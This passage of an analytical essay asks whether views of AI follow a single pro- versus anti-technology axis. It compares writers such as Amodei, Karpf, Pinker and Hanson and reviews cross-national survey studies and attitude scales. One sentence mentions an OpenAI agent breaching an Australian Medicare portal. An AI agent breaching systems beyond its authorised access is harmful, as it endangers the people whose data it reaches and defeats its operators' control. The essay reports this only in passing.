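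People who agree about the danger can fall on different sides of her distinction. A plan for one closely supervised company to build a superintelligence that keeps everyone safe is both very ambitious about AI and extremely static. Someone who wants dozens of companies to build weaker systems under strict liability rules is less ambitious about AI and more dynamic.

One critic of Toner accepts the distinction between dynamism and stasis but argues that change can be too fast for dynamism to work. People learn to cooperate when rules stay stable long enough for cooperation to benefit them, and competing sets of rules take time to develop. Cars, for instance, changed courtship by letting young couples get away from the neighbors, but societies had decades to adjust. If AI upset many such arrangements at once, people might no longer know which rules applied. The critic therefore wants societies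 to celebrate new housing, energy and medicine, but to decide collectively before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. Toner could reply that such a collective decision is what Postrel meant by stasis. Much depends on how fast AI will change society, and liking change in general doesn't settle that question.

Worry about AI is also common among the people who build it. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and become the latest in a long line of technological miracles. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei also says that companies must make AI more capable at a slower pace, so that work on the risks can keep up.

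At the end of November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a further experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable.

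Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers work, so in his view Ada and Ben, from the invented example, shouldn't treat their percentages as fixed.

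Some people who share Amodei's fears think he has done too little. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China for a slowdown lasting many years. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay may set one company back considerably and still be far too short to make AI safe. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number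 of researchers to safety work, which may matter more than the six weeks.

### Critics who think the danger is ordinary

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, runs the company that is winning it. He thinks regulation shapes what a technology becomes by rewarding some uses and punishing others, so nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

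Karpf does not share the fear of extinction. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he says that people in the industry who warn of doom believe it, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to believe it too. Zack Korman is harsher about the effects of that belief. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026), written after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, he argues that the real danger was mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse.

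Critics like these can want tighter control of AI companies than many people who fear extinction do. On a scale from faster to slower AI, Karpf would be near Amodei or closer to the slower end, but on a scale of extinction risk he would be near Andreessen, whose general politics of technology he rejects. Neither scale alone describes his views.

Other critics do think the warnings are a pose. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who himself fears that AI could cause human extinction, sorts their accusations into three in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some say companies advertise their products by calling them powerful enough to kill everyone. Some say talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular accusation, he says, is that frightened governments will restrict AI to a few large companies. Alexander replies that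 the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the industry are just as worried.

His first reply answers the charge of insincerity well, though a sincere warning can still draw attention away from other harms or help a large company. Neither reply does much to answer Karpf, who already grants that the industry's leaders mean what they say. Karpf objects that sincere people can be mistaken and can still be the wrong people to write the rules.

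### Two kinds of calm

Optimists about technology who expect no AI catastrophe can disagree with each other almost completely. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended progress in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doomers' scenarios "preposterous". The subtitle of his much longer November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Pinker notes there that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

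Pinker is calm about AI because he expects less of it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's argument that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. Alexander is more convincing about recent progress, since he predicted that larger models would overcome simple failures that Pinker expected to persist.

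Alexander and Pinker hardly differ in their general attitudes to technology, and Pinker writes that they "agree on almost everything". Their policies are also close, at least for now. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the novelist's voice, the critic Hollis Robbins (2026) has Rand observe that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and an industry body with state backing, while Alexander would limit computing power. But Robbins also has Alexander foreseeing a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research falls short, which is far from anything Pinker wants.

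The economist Robin Hanson is at least as fond of technology as Pinker. In *which political axis* (Hanson, 2023), he mostly agrees with Andreessen's manifesto, though he finds it uninspiring. Unlike Pinker, he can imagine machines taking over the world from people, and this bothers him much less than it bothers most people. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university's website, includes a 2023 article headed "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson, 2023), he suggests that fear of AI is partly prejudice against the idea of a metal mind.

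He also argues that a single project is unlikely to take over suddenly. Its AI would have to advance in one large jump, improve a wide range of abilities and stay secret for a long time, and he says each of these is rare in the history of technology. A commenter on a forum summary replied that the first two may go together, because an AI that could improve itself might advance quickly and broadly at once. If each condition had a 10% chance and they were independent, all three would occur together 0.1% of the time, but this would rise to 1% if the first two always came together.

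Someone with Hanson's values might agree with Alexander on the chance that machines will replace people, but find that outcome acceptable. The author who compared human extinction to the passing of hunter-gatherer cultures held a similar view. In most surveys, pollsters ask how likely extinction is and assume that everyone thinks it would be a disaster. That assumption is nearly always safe, but the answers would not show Hanson's opinion.

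### A chart with two axes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace the single pro- versus anti-technology axis with a chart of two axes, neither of which measures whether a person likes technology. The vertical axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously they take bottlenecks, such as regulation, professional norms and slow-moving organizations, which delay the effects of any invention.

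Technological determinists are at the top left. They expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck, as do many AI chief executives who predict a century of progress in a few years. People at the bottom right treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves and STABL, the research organization they are founding, at the top right. They expect AI to transform society, but they also expect people and institutions to largely set the pace.

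Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how these views differ. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A defender of existing arrangements answers that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years, rather than from drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think most people stop there. They want to ask whether trials could run faster, perhaps by simulating some of the testing on computers.

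They place some of the AI industry's strongest critics at the top left of the chart, because these critics rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep society safe. An accelerationist and a campaigner for a pause stand at opposite ends of a line from pro- to anti-technology, but they can share a corner of this chart, since both expect AI to overwhelm everything in its way and disagree only about whether to welcome it.

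"Determinism" is an unfair word for some of these critics. Lifland thinks superintelligence could overpower human institutions once it exists, but his plan depends on governments agreeing not to build it too soon, so he still treats building it as a choice. Karpf, another strong critic of the industry, doesn't belong at the top left because he denies that anything about AI is inevitable.

The axes are also labeled in a way that favors the people who drew them. Hardly anyone admits to failing to take something seriously, so the corner for people who take both things seriously is bound to look wise. More neutral labels would be how much AI could change society and how long institutions will slow it down, which are forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. The chart also has no axis for extinction risk, so it would put Amodei in the same corner as an accelerationist who wanted no safety rules.

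The table rates each view in this section on four scales. The entries are rough, and some of the people who hold these views would no doubt want to qualify them.

| View | General technology attitude | Expected power of AI | Extinction risk | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmore | Favorable to most of it so far | Possibly an "alien mind" | Serious | Pause AI |
| Alexander | Favorable | Beyond human | One in five to one in three | Safety research and limits on computing power |
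| Buterin | Very favorable | Beyond human | Serious | Speed up defensive technology and take unusual care with AI |
| Toner | Favorable to open experiment | High | Serious | Safety measures that avoid central control |
| Amodei | Very favorable | Beyond human in one field after another | Serious, but people can make it very small | Slow down without stopping |
| Karpf | Depends on who profits | Less than the industry believes | Not persuaded | Outside regulation of AI companies |
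| Pinker | Very favorable | Useful but limited | Very low | Ordinary regulation and liability |
| Hanson | Very favorable | Could succeed humanity | Sudden takeover unlikely, and successors acceptable | Let development continue |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Favorable | Transformative but gradual | One risk among several | Stronger institutions and resilience |

### How much can a handful of writers show?

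Almost everyone in the table likes technology, yet their views on extinction and policy vary widely. The table can't show whether a general attitude to technology predicts views on AI, because it leaves out nearly everyone who dislikes technology. Similarly, height would seem to matter little to basketball skill in a study of only professional players, because they are all tall. Adding Paul Kingsnorth, who rejects AI as part of a long industrial history he deplores, and a few thousand people like him might produce the expected correlation.

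The table also gives each view one row, however many people hold it. Writers get noticed for unusual combinations of opinion, and people who like AI because they like technology rarely write long essays to say so. One commenter who agreed with Elmore warned that favoring technology except for AI is an idiosyncratic position, because it doesn't match any standard ideology or political division. If so, the exceptions may be common on blogs and rare among voters.

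A few exceptions would do the single axis little harm. Suppose that general technology attitudes and attitudes to AI correlate at 0.7 in most of the public but at −0.7 among the exceptions, and that both groups have the same averages and spread. If 5% of people are exceptions, the overall correlation is

(0.95 × 0.7) − (0.05 × 0.7) = 0.63,

and technology attitudes still account for about 40% of the variance in attitudes to AI, down from 49%. If 20% are exceptions, the correlation falls to 0.42 and the share to about 18%. The single axis can therefore survive Buterin and Amodei easily, but not a fifth of the public who think as they do.

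*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* proposes adding an up/down axis for technology to the left-right axis of politics. The "up wing" consists of techno-utopians who want to transcend human limits, and the "down wing" consists of thinkers who criticize that ambition and the billionaires who pursue it. This axis would describe the quarrel between Andreessen and Karpf quite well. It would fit Amodei less well, because his hope of curing most diseases within a decade would place him on the up wing, near the accelerationists who oppose the rules he favors.

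Defenders of the single axis can reply that audiences place people with these views on it anyway. Amodei complains that critics have accused Anthropic of "doomerism" for discussing the risks, even though the company builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. If the defenders are right, the public would miss his careful distinctions, and the accusation is a small piece of evidence that some are missed.

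Even a rare opinion can matter a good deal when the person who holds it is able to act on it. For example, a single company was able to postpone its own training run.

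## Does a person's general view of technology predict their view of AI?

Essayists who are enthusiastic about technology but fear AI are easy to find, but only surveys can show how common such people are among everyone else. Surveys can also test whether a person's general view of technology predicts their view of AI.

The largest recent test is in *Conditional Values*, a paper that Sam Flanders and Melati Nungsari of the Asia School of Business in Kuala Lumpur released in October 2026. It uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running project that asks people in many countries the same questions. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria, Peru, Japan, Sweden and the United States. Fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known.

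### Two questions in 24 countries

The survey included a question on whether science and technology make the world better or worse, and another on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. On AI, 19,389 people chose "good" and 14,414 chose "bad", which is 57% favorable after weighting. The main analysis leaves out the other respondents, of whom 4,730 had never heard of AI and about 2,400 didn't know, didn't answer or never got the question.

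Flanders and Nungsari then trained a model to predict which side a person took. Its inputs were 287 other survey items, on subjects from religion and trust in government to email use, but not the name of the person's country. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They fitted it to 64% of the respondents, tuned it on 16% and tested it on the remaining 20%.

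They evaluated the model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen respondent who called AI good than to a randomly chosen one who called it bad. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The full model reached 0.769, so it ranked about 77 in 100 such pairs correctly.

The question about science and technology contributed more to these predictions than any other item. Flanders and Nungsari also fitted separate models for each country, ten times each on different random splits. The question was among the ten most useful items at least once in all 24 countries, and at least half the time in 20 of them. The next most consistent item, the respondent's gender, was in the top ten at least half the time in only five countries. The top-ten lists otherwise varied widely, typically sharing only about four items from one split to another.

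This is good evidence that people's general attitude to technology predicts their views of AI. Something else, such as education, could still have explained the link, if educated people liked both technology and AI for unrelated reasons. To check, Flanders and Nungsari fitted another model that compared people only with others in the same country and held ten other measures constant, including education and resources, trust in institutions, religion and openness to outsiders. The link remained for most kinds of people.

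The link between the two answers could also have arisen from the questionnaire itself. The questions are numbers 118 and 121, so people probably answered them moments apart, and someone who had just praised technology may have been in a mood to praise AI too. Nothing in the data can rule this out. But it seems unlikely to explain the large differences between countries, because the first answer would have to influence the second more in some countries than in others.

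### How much does the technology question add?

When Flanders and Nungsari removed the technology question and retrained the model, its AUC fell only from 0.769 to 0.747, meaning it ranked about 75 pairs in 100 correctly instead of 77. This small drop could be used to argue against a single axis, since the technology question is the best measure of it.

That would be a mistake, because a model can often recover what it has lost from items that overlap with the missing one. In an invented example, technology attitudes correlate at 0.4 with views of AI, and so does a measure of trust in experts. If the two measures are unrelated to each other, they account for 16% of the variance each and 32% together, and dropping either one loses 16 points. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other, however, the two together account for

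(0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 17.8%.

Dropping the technology question now loses only 1.8 points, although the question by itself still accounts for 16%. The 1.8 points measure what the question adds to the rest of the model, which can be far less than it predicts alone.

The drop may be small because other items overlap with this one, or simply because its effect is small. Dropping all the science and technology items together lowers the AUC to 0.746, hardly further than dropping this one alone, so no similar item in that group was making up for its absence. Any overlap would have to be with items on other subjects, such as education or a preference for leaving decisions to experts, both of which also helped to predict favorable views of AI.

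The strength of the link within groups of countries is a better guide. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values, without using the AI question. Within each group, they then estimated how the chance of a favorable answer to that question changes when optimism about science and technology rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread around the average.

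The last two columns of the table roughly convert their estimates into an AUC and a correlation. These are the values that a link of this strength would produce by itself if optimism followed a bell curve of the same width among people who called AI good and people who called it bad.

| Countries | Call AI good | Change per standard deviation of optimism | AUC alone | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
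| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | No clear link | – | – |
| Ten mixed countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru | 57.3% | +8.0 points | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Ten more secular countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States | 61.0% | +14.3 points | 0.70 | 0.34 |

In the more secular countries, answers to this one question could be used to rank about 70 pairs in 100 correctly, which is most of what the full model achieves with 287 items across all the countries. That is a substantial effect, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variance, and one of 0.18 for about 3%. These estimates adjust for the other ten measures, so the unadjusted correlations may well be higher.

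By the same figures, someone in the ten more secular countries who is one standard deviation above the average in optimism about technology has roughly a three in four chance of calling AI good for humanity. About a quarter of such people would therefore call it bad, so liking technology while thinking badly of AI is not a view found only on blogs. Many of these people may be worried about jobs or false information rather than extinction, which is what Vitalik Buterin fears.

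### Where the link fades

Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the four countries in the top row of the table, do not fit a single axis well. As a group, their people are the most favorable to AI and the least optimistic about science and technology. Within these countries, the estimated link between the two attitudes is slightly negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

In another test, Flanders and Nungsari predicted answers in each country using a model trained on the other 23. The average AUC was 0.654, compared with 0.769 for the model trained on people from every country. For the same four countries, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, it was below 0.55, which is little better than guessing. A model can't learn much from the rest of the sample about what leads people in these countries to call AI good.

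Part of the explanation may be that the percentages cover only people who had heard of AI and chose a side, and many people in Indonesia and Egypt had not heard of it. People who follow the news about AI in a country where many don't may be unusual in other ways. Translation could matter too, because Flanders and Nungsari did not test whether the questions mean the same in every language. The four countries still don't fit the axis, but these problems are reasons not to build a theory on their results.

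Differences between countries also need not match differences between people. On average, people in the ten more secular countries are more optimistic about technology than people in the four religious ones, but less likely to approve of AI. Within the secular countries, however, people who are optimistic about technology are more likely to approve of AI. Someone who compared only national averages could conclude that liking technology makes people dislike AI.

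Flanders and Nungsari also sorted individuals into eleven profiles by their values and social position, again without using the AI question. In nine of the eleven, people more optimistic about technology were clearly more likely to call AI good. Each standard deviation of optimism was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in a profile of religious people who belong to many associations, and about 17 among "secular cosmopolitan choice liberals". In the other two profiles, which contain about 23% of the sample, the link was small and uncertain.

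A person's profile is a weak predictor of whether they like AI. Favorable answers ranged from 49% among the religious social traditionalists to 62% among a group of secular people who value private choice, with three religious groups close behind at about 60%. Profile accounts for only 0.7% of the variance in answers. This share is small despite the 13-point gap because the profiles' averages are typically only 4 points from the overall average of 57%. Squaring 0.04 gives 0.0016, which is less than 1% of the total variance of a yes-or-no answer with 57% in favor (0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245).

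This low figure is evidence against the idea that people hold AI views as part of a package with their religion, family values and politics. Two secular liberals may disagree about AI nearly as often as a secular liberal and a religious traditionalist do. The figure does not measure the effect of technology attitudes, which vary a good deal within each profile. The exact profiles depend on technical choices, and many people changed groups when Flanders and Nungsari repeated the sorting with different settings. But the share of the variance between profiles stayed at about 1% or less when they weighted every country equally in forming the groups.

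### Did the link exist before ChatGPT?

By 2024, people asked about science and technology may already have been thinking of AI. If so, their views of technology and AI would agree to some extent simply because the questions overlapped. Older surveys are useful because AI was then a smaller part of what people meant by technology.

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a Pew Research Center telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Pew asked whether developments in science had had mostly positive, mostly negative or equally mixed effects on society, and whether AI had been mostly good or bad for society. About 65% of those who took a side called AI good, ranging from 43% in France to 85% in India.

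A person's view of science was again the strongest individual-level predictor, ahead of trust in institutions and gender, and was statistically significant in 19 of the 20 economies. After controlling for age, sex, education, religion, trust and country, Rice and Wu found that each step up the three-point scale multiplied the odds of calling AI good by 1.72. Two steps multiply the odds by almost 3, so if half of the people who think science does mostly harm called AI good, about 75% of otherwise similar people who think it does mostly good would too.

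Rice and Wu nonetheless call the effect small, because people's view of science accounted for only about 2% of the variance that the other measures left unexplained. This is consistent with the wide gap between the two ends of the scale, because few people were at the negative end and the average answer was 2.47 out of 3. A measure on which most people give similar answers can't account for much of the disagreement between them, even if it matters a lot for the few who answer differently.

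The link also varied by country, with a multiplier of 2.46 in Sweden and 2.14 in the United States, but only 1.45 in India, the country most favorable to AI, and 1.21 in Malaysia. Optimism about science seems to predict views of AI more strongly in rich Western countries than in much of Asia, although Taiwan, at 2.08, was close to the American figure.

The survey makes it unlikely that the link between attitudes to technology and attitudes to AI comes only from the recent debate about AI, because the link already existed when few people had used a capable chatbot. The survey does not prove that attitudes to technology cause attitudes to AI. Both could come from temperament, or from trust in the people in charge.

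### Is AI like other technologies?

If people judge AI as one more technology, the values that make them wary of other inventions should also make them wary of AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested this on 3,524 American adults in spring 2021. Before mentioning AI, they measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism (wanting more equality between groups), a general dislike of risk, and techno-skepticism. The techno-skepticism scale had four statements, including "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and a complaint that new technologies are more about profit than better lives.

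Techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI, as the single axis predicts. Individualists were more supportive, as they generally are of technology. But egalitarians and people who dislike risk were also more supportive, although earlier researchers had usually found them more skeptical of new technologies than other people. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that some egalitarians hoped automated decisions would be less prejudiced than human ones.

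The result for risk is harder to interpret because the analysis held techno-skepticism constant, and the dislike of risk that remains may be about things like dangerous sports. The egalitarian result is stronger evidence that people don't simply transfer their reactions from one technology to another, but it may no longer hold, because the public has heard much more since 2021 about biased algorithms and the wealth of AI companies.

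The model explained 27% of the variance in whether people expected to benefit personally from AI when it linked the four values directly to views of AI, and 13% without those links. Techno-skepticism was only one of the four values, so even in the United States, where it is a strong predictor, a researcher who measured it alone would miss much of what shapes opinion.

Support for regulating AI was largely separate from support for using it. Older and more conservative Americans were less supportive than others of both AI use and government regulation of it, while people with higher incomes and people in cities were more supportive of both. These results don't fit a single pro- versus anti-technology axis, on which people less keen on AI would be keener to restrict it. Views of government probably influenced these groups' answers more than views of technology did.

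Acceptance of AI also depends on the field in which people encounter it, such as healthcare, policing or driving, according to Biały, Elliot and Meckin's (2025) review of 251 studies of public attitudes published since 2011. The Americans in the 2021 survey made some distinctions of this kind, though fewer than computer science students did. Older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in autonomous weapons and in predicting crime. Someone's opinion of the police may predict their view of police software better than their opinion of technology does.

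In the Dutch study *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, Većkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2023) asked 614 people in two samples about AI, nanotechnology (the use of extremely small materials) and human gene editing. People who described themselves as spiritual were more skeptical of all three, and so were people who disliked tampering with nature. Religious people were consistently more skeptical only of gene editing. According to a summary from the University of Amsterdam (2023), where some of the researchers work, political ideology made no difference, and spiritual people tended to trust science less.

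These results are consistent with people having both a general attitude to new technology and separate attitudes to particular inventions. Spirituality, distrust of science and unease about tampering with nature affect attitudes to all three technologies, much as a single axis would require. Religion mainly affects attitudes to the one that alters human beings, presumably because many religions have teachings about human life. AI could likewise attract its own objections, for instance if people came to see it as a rival to the soul or to human authority.

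Genetically modified food is a clearer case of opposition to a particular technology. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023) examines whether people who were strongly negative about genetic modification were also strongly negative on two general questions, one about trust in science and one about hype. Of 105 strong opponents of genetic modification, 92 were not strongly negative on either general question. The paper proposes that there are two kinds of skeptic, those who doubt science across the board and those, often older and well educated, who object to particular technologies.

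People who distrusted technology in general were still more likely than others to strongly oppose genetic modification, but most strong opponents did not have that general distrust. A correlation can hold across a whole population even when most people at one extreme are exceptions to it. If strong opponents of AI resemble strong opponents of genetically modified food, a general question about technology would fail to identify most of them, and they are the people most likely to join a campaign.

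### Is the general attitude itself one line?

A person's general attitude to technology may not fit on the single line from "worse" to "better" used so far. In *The Public Face of Science Across the World*, Nisbet and Nisbet used the answers of 81,000 people in 54 countries to an earlier round of the World Values Survey (2010 to 2014) to build two separate scores. The optimism score combined three questions, on whether science and technology make life healthier and easier, whether they will bring opportunities to the next generation, and whether the world is better off because of them. The reservations score combined three others, on whether science breaks down ideas of right and wrong, whether people depend too much on science and too little on faith, and whether knowing about science is unimportant in daily life.

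Nisbet and Nisbet found that optimism and reservations were only weakly correlated, whereas they would be strongly negatively correlated if general attitudes to technology fell on a single axis. The two scores also had different predictors. People in richer and more democratic countries were less optimistic once the analysis controlled for their country's scientific output, but neither wealth nor democracy predicted reservations. Men and people with secure incomes were more optimistic, while education was the only social or economic characteristic associated with reservations.

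However, the weak correlation makes optimism and reservations look more separate than they are, because the measure of reservations is unreliable. Its alpha was only 0.55, against 0.74 for optimism. Random error in two scores weakens the correlation between them, so even if optimism and reservations were exact opposites, the measured correlation would be only about −0.64 (the square root of 0.74 × 0.55, with a negative sign). A hypothetical measured correlation of −0.2 would correspond to a true one of about −0.31.

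People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would further obscure the relation between optimism and reservations, because agreeing raises both scores. Some traits did go with a higher score on one and a lower score on the other, as we would expect if attitudes lay on a single axis. Religious people were less optimistic and had more reservations, while people who believe in economic competition were more optimistic and had fewer.

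The three questions about reservations concern morality, faith and personal relevance. None is about danger, so someone who loves science but worries about engineered viruses would have no chance to say so. The techno-skepticism scale used by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues comes closer to that kind of worry because it includes a statement that technology is "dangerous and unmanageable".

In the newer results, the question that predicted views of AI in 24 countries is very similar to the third question about optimism, and Flanders and Nungsari did not measure reservations. Their single scale may not distinguish people who are ambivalent about technology from people who are indifferent to it. A future survey that measured hopes and fears about technology separately might well predict views of AI better than the single question does. That would strengthen the claim that general attitudes to technology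 predict views of AI, but it would also suggest that those general attitudes don't fall on a single axis.

### Good for humanity, or likely to end it?

The surveys that link general attitudes to technology with attitudes to AI asked whether AI is good or bad, whether respondents expected to benefit from it, or whether they supported its use. None asked about extinction risk, and a respondent who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone could still answer any of these questions favorably.

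People can say that AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as an important issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from the early summer of 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% gave both answers, so a quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. It is hard to know what these voters believe about the risk.

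In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues separated three of the judgments involved, though they asked about extinction from any cause. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in their online American samples and 15% in a Chinese sample. About two-thirds to 70% of each sample said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Robin Hanson's calm about the end of the human species is therefore more common than it appears, though few of these respondents are likely to share his reasons.

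The third judgment was how much priority to give the problem. The typical American respondent in one survey said that the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked some of them the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how people ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other current problems. Because priorities did not follow from stated probabilities, a general attitude to technology could in principle affect one without affecting the other.

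*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a 2025 study of Americans, comes closest to examining how attitudes to technology relate to fears of extinction from AI ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe). According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, people more familiar with technology took a more positive view of AI, and extreme fears were not the norm. But familiarity is different from approval. Dario Amodei, for example, knows AI about as well as anyone and fears it more than most of the public does. The positive view was also of AI's general effects, not of extinction risk specifically.

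Surveys published in 2025 and 2026 seem not to have reported how a general technology attitude correlates with belief in extinction from AI. Nor can anyone work it out from the correlations they did report. Suppose that technology attitudes correlate at 0.34 with calling AI good, the rough figure for the more secular countries, and that calling AI good correlates at −0.5 with expecting extinction, an invented figure. The correlation between technology attitudes and expecting extinction could then be anywhere in the range

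(0.34 × −0.5) ± √((1 − 0.34²) × (1 − 0.5²)),

which runs from −0.98 to 0.64. Enthusiasts for technology might hardly ever expect extinction, or they might expect it more than other people do. If the two attitudes were connected only through the judgment that AI is good or bad, the correlation would be −0.17, and technology attitudes would account for about 3% of the variance in expectations of extinction.

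## Do the public's worries about AI form one scale or several?

If people had a single attitude to AI, a question about whether AI is good or bad could stand in fairly well for a question about extinction. Researchers have looked for separate attitudes by asking people many questions about AI, and have found between one and twelve dimensions in the answers, depending on the study.

### A questionnaire built to find one attitude

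Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, designed the ATTARI-12, a short questionnaire meant to give each person a single score. They wrote 24 statements about AI, removed those that were ambiguous, repetitive or too specific about the kind of AI they meant, and kept twelve. Four concern what people think about AI, four how they feel about it, and four what they would do. Each group has two favorable and two unfavorable statements.

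Stein and colleagues first tested their twelve-statement questionnaire on 490 American online workers. If answers depended on one attitude plus random error, a model with a single factor would reproduce the correlations among the statements, but this model fitted poorly. Separating thoughts, feelings and intentions did not improve the fit. Adding a factor shared only by the unfavorable statements did improve it, and the new model scored 0.98 on the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect. The general attitude accounted for 79% of the variance the statements shared, and the factor for unfavorable wording accounted for the other 21%. Stein and colleagues regard the second factor as a side effect of wording and call the questionnaire "essentially unidimensional".

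The single score is stable over time. When 150 German students answered a translated version twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.80. Among the Americans, the score also correlated at 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants such as Alexa and at 0.68 with attitudes to robots. General attitude to AI therefore accounts for 36% and 46% of the variance in these attitudes, a substantial share but less than half.

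Some of that general attitude may be distrust of people in power. In a third sample, of 298 Americans, those who tended to believe in conspiracies thought worse of AI, and more agreeable people thought better of it. But age, gender and all the personality measures together accounted for only 14% of the variance in these attitudes.

The ATTARI-12 is good evidence that people have a general attitude to AI, but weaker evidence that they have only one. Stein and colleagues discarded the statements most likely to reveal attitudes to particular uses. The twelve they kept are about AI in general, so they can't be used to identify someone who wants AI in hospitals but not in police stations.

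### Hopes and fears as separate scores

In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, the psychologists Schepman and Rodway (2022) argue that attitudes to AI have two dimensions, one positive and one negative. Their 20 statements give each person a score on both, and a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure chosen in advance, supported this division. Stein and colleagues object that acceptance and fear of AI "merely cover different poles of the same spectrum".

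The choice between one score and two matters most for ambivalent people. On the ATTARI-12, someone who strongly agrees with all twelve statements, favorable and unfavorable, gets the same score as someone who picks the midpoint every time. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, which presents a ten-statement version of that scale, Schepman and Rodway (2026) argue that a general scale ought to capture the ambivalence in public attitudes, which a pair of scores can do.

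Two dimensions can appear even when people have only one attitude, because some people tend to agree with any statement. In an invented example, attitude to AI accounts for 50% of the variance in each answer, the habit of agreeing for 10%, and chance for the rest. Two favorable statements then correlate at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A favorable and an unfavorable statement correlate at −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, because the habit partly offsets the attitude. With six statements of each kind, the favorable and unfavorable totals correlate at only −0.6, and a principal components analysis would find a second dimension carrying 13% of the variance. This dimension would reflect only the habit of agreeing, but a researcher might name it "fear of AI".

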